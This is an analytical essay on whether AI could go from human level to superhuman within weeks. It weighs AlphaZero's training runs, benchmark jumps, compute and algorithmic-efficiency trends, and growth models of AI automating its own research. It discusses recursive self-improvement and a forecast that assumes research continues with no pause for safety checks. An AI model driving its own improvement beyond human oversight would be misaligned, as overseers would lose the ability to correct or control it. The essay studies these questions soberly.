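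The long trend may not exist. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined several datasets on premodern growth and found very little support for Kremer's pattern. Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single change in the 18th and 19th centuries explains this at least as well as an acceleration going back to the first farmers. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. A commenter on Garfinkel's post, who had built an elaborate statistical model of the same history, agreed that with data this poor, mathematics is not obviously better than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

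### Go, chess and the perfect simulator

Game results are much better data. They include the clearest case of a machine going from beginner to far beyond every human within days, although it is now several years old. The 2016 version of AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that it overtook the 2016 program after 36 hours. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, which used one method for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess).

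| Program and game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Won 100 games of 100 |
| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 40 days | AlphaGo Master, an improved AlphaGo | Won 89 games of 100 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, a leading chess program | Won 155, lost 6, drew 839 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion shogi program | Won 91% |
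| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | Won 61% |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so AlphaZero passed every human player, from beginner to world champion, within that time.

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to generate AlphaZero's practice games, and 16 newer ones to train its network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained on 64 graphics processors, and other machines played its practice games. Once trained, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, while the program that beat Lee Sedol used 48.

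Hardware helped this much only because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million practice games in three days, with a correct result for each. A person playing one-hour games day and night would take about 560 years. Playing against itself also gave the program an equally strong opponent at every stage, so the games were never hopeless or too easy. Most work lacks these advantages. Researchers cannot simulate a new drug's effect on a patient a million times and know that each result is right, and AI researchers still need a real training run to find out whether a promising training method works.

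The hours in the table also leave out the research that produced the method. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, by AI Impacts, measures how long the whole field took. Chess programs needed about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. AI Impacts also estimates that Go programs needed more than 30 years. The last part of the range could take less time. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and beat Lee Sedol, a far stronger player, five months later.

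Christiano thinks that training time is almost irrelevant to takeoff. Machine-learning systems often go from terrible to excellent within days of training, but he cares about how much better each finished system is than the last. Training time would matter if two successive models lay on opposite sides of the entire human range, the first well below it and the second far above. The first human-level AI would then be a half-trained version of the superhuman one, and takeoff would last only as long as the rest of the training run. In chess and Go, by contrast, programs were for years better than most human players but worse than the best.

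### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

General-purpose models have improved quickly on recent benchmarks, without a simulator for each game. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish strong models.

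The first score is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI released in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI's page on the new set, says the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but not by enough to matter. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early model would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

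ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's revised April paper. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months later. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and it is the fair one to compare with other models' scores. On the same day Astra scored 99.9%, about 37 percentage points higher, with a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text.

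No gains in the history of chess programs come close to these. But the FrontierMath rise took 14 months, and it would have to be 15 times as fast to fit into four weeks. The ARC-AGI-3 rise would have to be about six times as fast. Both happened while people directed most of the research and companies spent heavily on more hardware, so they show how quickly scores can rise before AI does most of its own research, but not what would happen afterwards.

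Percentage scores also make improvement look more sudden than it is. On an athletics test with 50 high-jump bars, all between 1.95 and 2.05 metres, an athlete who improved from 1.90 to 2.10 metres would go from 0% to 100% by jumping about a tenth higher. A benchmark whose problems are all similarly difficult works the same way, and its makers usually choose problems slightly too hard for the best models at the time. The score stays near zero while models improve towards that level, and near 100% however much they improve beyond it.

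A saturated test also covers only what its makers put in it, so saturating two benchmarks does not establish general superiority. The FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so a high score is strong evidence that a model can solve hard, well-posed problems but much weaker evidence that it can choose which problems are worth solving. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which is below the human level, and the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

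### How wide is the human range?

As part of his case for a short takeoff, Bostrom argues that the dullest and the cleverest person, in his words an "infra-idiot" and an "ultra-Einstein", might be close together on a scale that covers all possible minds. The gap only looks vast to people. He adds, according to *Superintelligence 6*, that people may miss real progress in AI systems that are still below human level because all of them look stupid. An AI might seem to get nowhere for years and then overtake everyone almost at once.

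Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, objects that even if the range of human intelligence is narrow, an AI could take decades to cross it. Bostrom would have to assume rapid progress to conclude that it would take days or weeks. A commenter replied that any sensible measure of distance between minds should bear some relation to the time needed to get from one to the other. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how to convert distance into time, which is what the dispute is about.

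Chess is one of the few fields in which the range of human skill can be measured. Players have Elo ratings, which rise as they beat stronger opponents. A novice might be rated about 1,000, while the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, is 2,882. The best programs are rated around 3,600, though on lists that rate programs against each other and are only roughly comparable with human lists. By this measure, the gap between a novice and Carlsen is well over twice the gap between Carlsen and the best programs. Part of the reason may be that near-perfect chess ends in a draw, which limits how high ratings can go, so the result may not hold for science or politics.

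Chess programs took half a century to cross the range of human ability, which supports Fodor. Crossing it in four weeks would have required progress more than 600 times faster. AlphaZero crossed it in four hours, which supports Bostrom, but it had a perfect simulator of the game, and researchers had already found the right method. Fodor also wrote that history contains no example of a project going from clearly below human ability to clearly above it within days or weeks. This is still true of research projects, but the AlphaZero paper, published the same month, described a training run that did so.

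A general system also has to cross the range of human ability at many different tasks. Machines passed the best chess players in the 1990s or 2000s and the best Go players in 2016 or 2017, but in September 2026 the best model was still below people on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness. The first human-level system will already be superhuman at some tasks, so the length of takeoff will depend on the tasks at which it is still weakest. The fastest crossings on record are weak evidence of how long those tasks will take.

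## What growth in compute, data and algorithms delivers in four weeks

The simplest way for AI to become superhuman within weeks of reaching human level would be for present trends to continue. Developers train each new model with more compute and better methods than the last, and test scores keep rising. If the gap between human-level and superhuman AI were small enough, four more weeks of this progress would close it, and no AI system would need to improve another.

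Four weeks are a thirteenth of a year, so anything that grows by a factor g in a year grows by the thirteenth root of g in four weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. For algorithmic efficiency, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold. Their product, effective compute, therefore grows thirtyfold a year, three times the deliberately cautious rate that Genewein and colleagues use. The thirteenth roots are:

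5^(1/13) ≈ 1.13 for training compute

6^(1/13) ≈ 1.15 for algorithmic efficiency

30^(1/13) ≈ 1.30 for effective compute

In four weeks, then, developers gain about 13% more training compute and 15% more efficiency, which together make 30% more effective compute.

### What one index point is worth

Two other trends track ability more directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, so models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

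| Measure | Growth in a year | Growth in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 5-fold | 13% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 15% |
| Effective compute | 30-fold | 30% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | 14 points | 1.1 points |
| Time horizon, doubling every 89 days | 17-fold | 24% |
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | 8-fold | 17% |

One point is about the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, two OpenAI models that held the record one after the other last winter. It is also much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, such as GPT-5.5 Pro's, whose 90% interval is almost six points wide. GPT-5 scores 24 points above the original GPT-4, so four weeks of progress at the present pace would cover less than a twentieth of that gap.

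The index rises by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, so adding 30% raises it only a little. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate a gain of about 6.5 points each time compute grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, 30% more effective compute would add 1.7 points, somewhat more than the trend shows. Their estimate compares models across the whole record, and newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so it may include some of the gain from algorithms. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two effects, and their estimate converts to about four points per 2.7-fold increase, or one point in four weeks. Another advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about 40 times as much effective compute by the first estimate and nearly 400 times as much by the second.

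If the trend continues, a model time horizon of 16 hours would grow to 19 or 20 hours in four weeks. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that ceiling in the spring of 2026, so nobody can say with confidence how fast the best horizons are growing now. On the same trend, growing from 16 hours to 20,000 hours, or ten years of one expert's work, would take about ten doublings. That is two and a half years at the faster doubling time and nearly three and a half at the slower one. Fitting about three years of today's progress into four weeks would require a 39-fold speed-up. This measure is crude, because most of METR's evidence comes from software tasks and one expert's decade is a far lower bar than the ten thousand experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

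The growth in training compute is also less certain than the fivefold figure suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024, or 3% to 21% in four weeks. Outsiders have had little data since then, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, says that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, or about 10% in four weeks. Training compute can grow faster than that stock only while developers keep giving training runs a larger share of it or running them for longer.

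### How fast do algorithms improve?

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Ho and colleagues first needed to know how much ability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same. They looked at three families of models from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each of which contained models of several sizes made with the same methods and data. On their scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, ability rose by 0.168 for every 2.7-fold increase in compute. They then measured how much better leading models became each year after allowing for their compute, which was 0.297. Dividing the second number by the first and converting back to compute gives

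e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

So each year a developer needs about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same ability. But the estimate varies widely between model families. Using only LLaMA 2 models gives a fourfold yearly improvement, while using only LLaMA 3.1 models gives a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

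Other methods haven't narrowed the range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a rate of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, based on falling prices for models of fixed ability on a test of graduate-level science, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The published estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) run from threefold to sixtyfold. Anson Ho's best guess in the February article for Epoch AI is tenfold, including improvements made after pretraining, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though he says the guess could easily change.

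Estimates of efficiency growth differ enormously over a year but only modestly over four weeks. Threefold yearly growth raises efficiency by 9% in four weeks, tenfold growth by 19%, and fiftyfold growth by 35%. Even if efficiency grows fiftyfold a year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute rises by only 53% in four weeks. No growth rate in this literature would produce anything close to a tenfold gain within a month.

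### Gains that depend on scale

To multiply compute by efficiency is to assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small and very large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out where the gain came from.

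The researchers took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and varied one component at a time. For each variation, they measured how much compute the network needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older design, the LSTM, together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

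Next they trained networks of different sizes. To reach a modest standard of prediction, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a higher standard, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas improvements to Transformers after 2017 helped about equally at every size in the experiment.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the amount of compute that developers used in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers would contribute a factor of 352. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text, would contribute another 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,400, or nearly twelve doublings. The first two changes, whose value grows with compute, account for more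 than ten of those doublings (88% of the total).

The usual yearly rates may therefore combine gains from new algorithms with gains from using old ones at larger scale. Suppose developers adopt a method that makes every Transformer twice as efficient, then spend several years training ever larger models without inventing anything else. Compared with ordinary Transformers, their efficiency doubles once and then stays flat, but compared with LSTMs it appears to grow by 63% a year, because larger models gain more from the earlier switch to Transformers.

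This matters for a takeoff of weeks because hardly any new hardware can arrive in that time. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the same experiments as showing improvement of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale, or 3% in four weeks. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a similar 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise attributes most progress at the frontier to compute. It finds that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, compared with 7.5-fold for the algorithmic improvements that developers share.

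Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how a software intelligence explosion could stall. Normally, ability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. In their model, it depends on T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 100 and A is 50, the result is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles the result to 10,000, but raising A to a million leaves it at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms.

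There are good reasons not to take this too literally. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the results to more than 10²², a factor of at least 100,000. They also didn't test better data or reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's February article gives a counterexample. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does far better on a broad knowledge test than GPT-3 did in 2020, although the two took about the same compute to train. The improvement implies a two- to fivefold gain per year at constant compute, or 5% to 13% in four weeks.

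Researchers may also have found methods suited to ever larger computers because they expected to have them. If their hardware stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and check, so a fixed stock of chips would limit both the search for better methods and the gains from them.

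### Text, synthetic data and practice problems

Larger training runs also need more data. Under Chinchilla scaling, the size of the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The compute for a run is roughly proportional to their product, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of text must grow about 2.2 times each year. A training set of ten trillion tokens would have to exceed 500 trillion after five years, which is faster growth than people's writing can supply. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

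A shortage of text need not stop AI from improving, because much recent progress seems to have come from better data rather than more of it. Developers filter out poor text and have models write new text aimed at the skills they want. They also build reinforcement-learning environments, practice problems with automatic checkers. Epoch AI's article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments, and that Surge AI, which supplies data to developers, had over a billion dollars in revenue by August 2025.

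DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. Imitation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, which helps a developer run more copies, but a takeoff requires abilities that no earlier model had.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate ten trillion tokens a day, so a company could produce enough training text within four weeks. But a model learns little from its own text unless something separates its good answers from its bad ones. Automatic checkers can often do this in mathematics and programming, though how widely the approach works in other fields is an open question. Chan and colleagues also point out that people may struggle to supply useful demonstrations for a system already better than they are.

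Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pretraining text to bring a single boost, because bad text can only be removed once. They think practice problems are more likely to bring continued gains, because AI systems could help to design them. A human-level system might write thousands of these problems in its first week. If they taught skills that carry over to unrelated work, AI could become more capable without new chips or human text. This seems the most likely way for data to contribute to a fast takeoff, but because it involves AI improving AI, it belongs more to the second argument than to the first.

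### Spare chips and missing insights

The trends are averages over many companies and several years. The best argument for a jump is that, even if the trends are accurate, progress could suddenly exceed them, because the resources for a much better system might already exist and need only one change to put them to use. Writers on AI call this unused potential an overhang. A developer might tap it by switching chips to a new purpose, or by finding an insight that lets existing chips do far more.

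Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Stopping that work and putting every research chip into one run would seem to give the run ten times the usual compute. At a growth rate of 30-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals about eight months of progress.

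Compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run. In four weeks, a fixed set of chips can do about 8% of its yearly work, which is less than the 10% that the final training runs used over the year. If the company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold during the year, the last four weeks would account for about 13% of the year's compute. Devoting four weeks of compute entirely to training would therefore provide roughly as much as the company's final runs normally use in a year. Those runs produce several models, so putting all of it into one would make that model larger than usual, but not ten times larger. Taking chips from customers would add to the total, though the developer would also have given up all its experiments for the month. A longer takeoff would benefit much more from reassigned chips than a takeoff of weeks.

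A missing insight has no such limit. The largest one on record is the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was equivalent to about 77 times more compute at the scales in use in 2017. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, arrived in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run. At today's rate of progress, 30-fold a year, the Transformer would be worth about a year and a quarter of progress and reasoning about eight months.

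*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the human brain may learn with 100,000 times less computation than a future human-level model. A new method that closed this gap on existing chips would bring more than three years of progress at once, enough to reach superhuman AI if it were three years away. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might perform worse than today's at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers who test their ideas on small models would discard such an algorithm. The chips to run it might already be in place, but someone would have to pay for a large experiment even though the method had failed in all the small ones.

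Developers also keep some of their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developer-specific methods change the compute needed to reach a given ability by as much as 61-fold. A company with inefficient methods could make a large, sudden gain by copying a rival, but this route isn't open to the leader, which is the company most likely to build the first human-level system.

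If overhangs of this kind were common, the best score on the Epoch index should sometimes jump. The largest jump since GPT-4 came with the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous record holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three months later the full o1 added another six. The best score rose by nearly 13 points in the six months to December 2024, a little under twice the present pace. The next eleven records, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each added between 0.3 and 3.2 points. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 167, about 4.5 points more than Fable 5, according to Epoch AI's page on the model.

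The record contains steps, and the largest coincided with a real change of method. But even that step was worth less than six months of progress at the present rate. Reasoning seems to have sped up later progress more than it raised scores at the outset. According to Epoch AI, models without reasoning were improving by six points a year, and models with it by 14. Making progress a little more than twice as fast is a remarkable result for one idea, but fitting a year of progress into four weeks would require a thirteenfold speed-up.

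The timing does not fit this account neatly. Ho and colleagues found that ability began growing 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, several months before o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to the same month, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. On simulated data with no acceleration, Ho and colleagues' method still reported one 38% of the time, so the exact date deserves little weight.

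A smooth index is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses release dates, and a company may have had a model, or the idea behind it, for months before release. Different companies hold the record at different times, so one company's jump may not show up if it only catches up with a rival. The index would not show a four-week takeoff until it was over. Under realistic conditions, Ho and colleagues' method needs two to three months of data to detect that progress has doubled in speed, and almost as much to detect an eightfold acceleration.

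If the Transformer and reasoning models are the only two changes of this size since 2012, the chance of one in any four-week period is roughly 1 in 85, because thirteen years contain 169 such periods. Both changes would also have amounted to less than two years of progress at today's rate. The odds are better if the missing insight is what brings AI to human level, since the same discovery might then take it well past that level, much as Yudkowsky expects. They would also be better if millions of AI researchers started looking for the next insight the day human-level AI arrived.

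## Growth models of AI that improves AI

The second argument for a takeoff within weeks is that AI systems will take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Economists and AI researchers use growth models to work out how fast this could happen.

Bostrom's 2014 book contains the simplest one:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first. After the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so a system that becomes twice as capable applies about twice the effort. If recalcitrance stays the same, the system then improves twice as fast, but it also has twice as far to go before it doubles again. Each doubling therefore takes as long as the last, which is exponential growth.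 Doublings get shorter only if recalcitrance falls or if effort rises more than in proportion to capability. Bostrom gave neither quantity a unit, so a date cannot be calculated from their ratio.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had already put numbers on a faster kind of growth in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). In his series, the first doubling of machine ability takes two years. Machines that are twice as good then need half as long for the next doubling, so later ones take one year, six months, three months and so on:

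2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

As in Kremer's hyperbolic growth, the quantity becomes infinite on a fixed date, here after four years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Most of the series is slow. Fewer than four weeks remain only after six doublings, when the machines are already 64 times as capable as they were at the start. A takeoff lasting weeks therefore requires the first human-level system to appear near the end of the series.

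Solomonoff's numbers also leave out the possibility that improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, include this possibility in a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half while the number of researchers doubles, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the whole series takes eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they last three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. The pace stays constant if each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

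### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues express the same contest with an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, which here stands for the quality of AI software in general, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the amount of research labour. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the "fishing out" effect. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

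Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ ÷ A^β

This closely resembles Bostrom's ratio, with effort in the numerator and difficulty in the denominator. If λ and β both equal 1, software that is twice as good needs twice as many researchers to keep improving at the same percentage rate. A company has to hire those extra researchers until AI does all the research, after which better software supplies them.

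Chan and colleagues therefore set E proportional to A. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. An improvement might instead make each researcher more capable, and in that case they assume that the gain is worth as much as the extra copies would have been. They call that assumption "potentially questionable". Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, gives

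(1/A) dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), with c = k^λ.

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, so automated research speeds itself up. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls and the acceleration fades. Solomonoff's series needs λ − β to equal 1, which would be true if doubling the number of researchers doubled the pace of research and improvements never got harder to find.

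*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* relaxes the assumption that E keeps pace with A. In its model, some research tasks still need people, so research capacity can grow no faster than effective compute grows or the share of human-only tasks shrinks, whichever is slower. If A doubles but the remaining human tasks let capacity rise by only 41%, E grows as the square root of A. With the values Chan and colleagues use, r would then drop from about 1.4 to about 0.7, and progress could fade even if a developer had millions of copies available.

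### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which come from studies of past AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the recent pace at which better software alone doubles training efficiency. The next four then take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. After nine doublings the growth rate is more than ten times what it was, and the time that has passed is

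4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

If the doublings continued forever, they would take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.24, or nearly 19 months, at which point the equation reaches its singularity. In the first four weeks after automation, software improves by about 14%, much as it does now. The last four weeks before the singularity begin after about 11 doublings, when software is already some 2,000 times better than at the start. The equation allows enormous progress in those four weeks, but they come almost a year and a half after AI takes over the research. A takeoff measured from median-human AI could still last less than four weeks if such a system arrived long after AI had automated its own research.

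The singularity itself shouldn't be taken literally. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have steps that must be done in order and that hardware speed is limited, and Ord objects that each generation of AI takes time to produce.

The example starts at today's pace, even though the developer has just replaced a few thousand researchers with possibly millions. If the larger workforce immediately made research eight times faster, every doubling would take an eighth as long, and the singularity would arrive in week 10 instead of month 19. With a twentyfold speed-up, it would arrive within four weeks.

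At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect the speed to less than double. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last instead of 76%.

| Immediate speed-up from automation | Time to the singularity if λ = 1.40 | Time to the singularity if λ = 0.6 |
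|---|---|---|
| None | 19 months | 41 months |
| 2-fold | 9 months | 21 months |
| 8-fold | 10 weeks | 5 months |
| 32-fold | 2.5 weeks | 5.6 weeks |

According to the equation, raising the workforce from 2,000 to 20 million would immediately speed up research 250-fold at λ = 0.6, and the series would end within a week. At λ = 1.40, the speed-up would be 400,000-fold and the series would end in about two minutes. Two minutes is implausibly short, so the equation must leave out something important, most obviously the compute that researchers need for experiments. Whether the second argument leads to weeks or years depends at least as much on what the equation leaves out as on r.

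### How well does anyone know r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software with the growth of the effort that produced it. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If software efficiency doubled six times while cumulative effort doubled four times, r would be 1.5.

The values in the worked example are averages from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the distinct authors who had published in each subfield. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with an acceleration that fades.

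Using author counts to measure research labour can make the estimate of r too high or too low. Suppose efficiency doubles six times while the number of authors in a narrow field doubles four times, which gives an r of 1.5. If the improvements also depend on a faster-growing neighbouring field, and all the relevant labour together doubles six times, the true r is 1. If the neighbouring field grows more slowly, the estimate is too low.

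Chan and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be too high because compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on larger computers, as the Transformer's did.

They also list reasons why the true value could be higher. Most estimates cover only pretraining, not gains from post-training or from better software around the model. More capable researchers may be worth more than an equivalent number of copies. AI researchers might also find ways to learn more from small experiments, or improve algorithms without experiments at all. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say whether they outweigh the help that past researchers got from growing compute.

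The estimates may not even measure the right thing. They use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs. Chan and colleagues say a proper estimate would combine training efficiency with running efficiency, and that the returns to research might differ between them.

Eth and Davidson gathered estimates of r from other kinds of software, most of them by Epoch AI. The central value for training image-recognition systems was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for the amount of practice that game-playing systems need, and 3.5, the highest, for programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. They also made a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Typical algorithms improved by 28%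 a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which makes r about 4, though they warn that this figure is especially uncertain.

After allowing for gains in ability as well as efficiency, they guessed that r is currently between 1 and 4. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1, so the evidence they collected barely favours values of r on either side of 1.

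Their examples also show how long even a strong feedback loop can take. If software doubles in a month when AI takes over the research and r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The whole series of doublings takes about 81 days, or nearly 12 weeks, and software does not quite double in the first four weeks. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still bring fast progress for a while if it starts fast. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

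### Simulating the explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned these ideas into a forecast. They start with AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that compute then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The forecast depends on four uncertain inputs.

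| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain from extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room left for better software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Unlike Chan and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden include compute for experiments in the equation. They assume that research depends equally on thinking and on experiments, which halves the exponent on the number of researchers from λ = 0.6 to p = 0.3. Doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by only 23%, and even a ten-thousandfold increase would make research just 16 times faster.

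They gathered several rough estimates of the immediate speed-up. AI researchers estimated 10-fold, 21-fold or 28-fold, depending on how the question was worded. Their own economic model gave 15-fold, the product of 2.8-fold from having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5-fold from having each one think 30 times faster. They set their middle estimate lower, at eightfold, because weaker AI systems would probably have found some of the easy improvements already.

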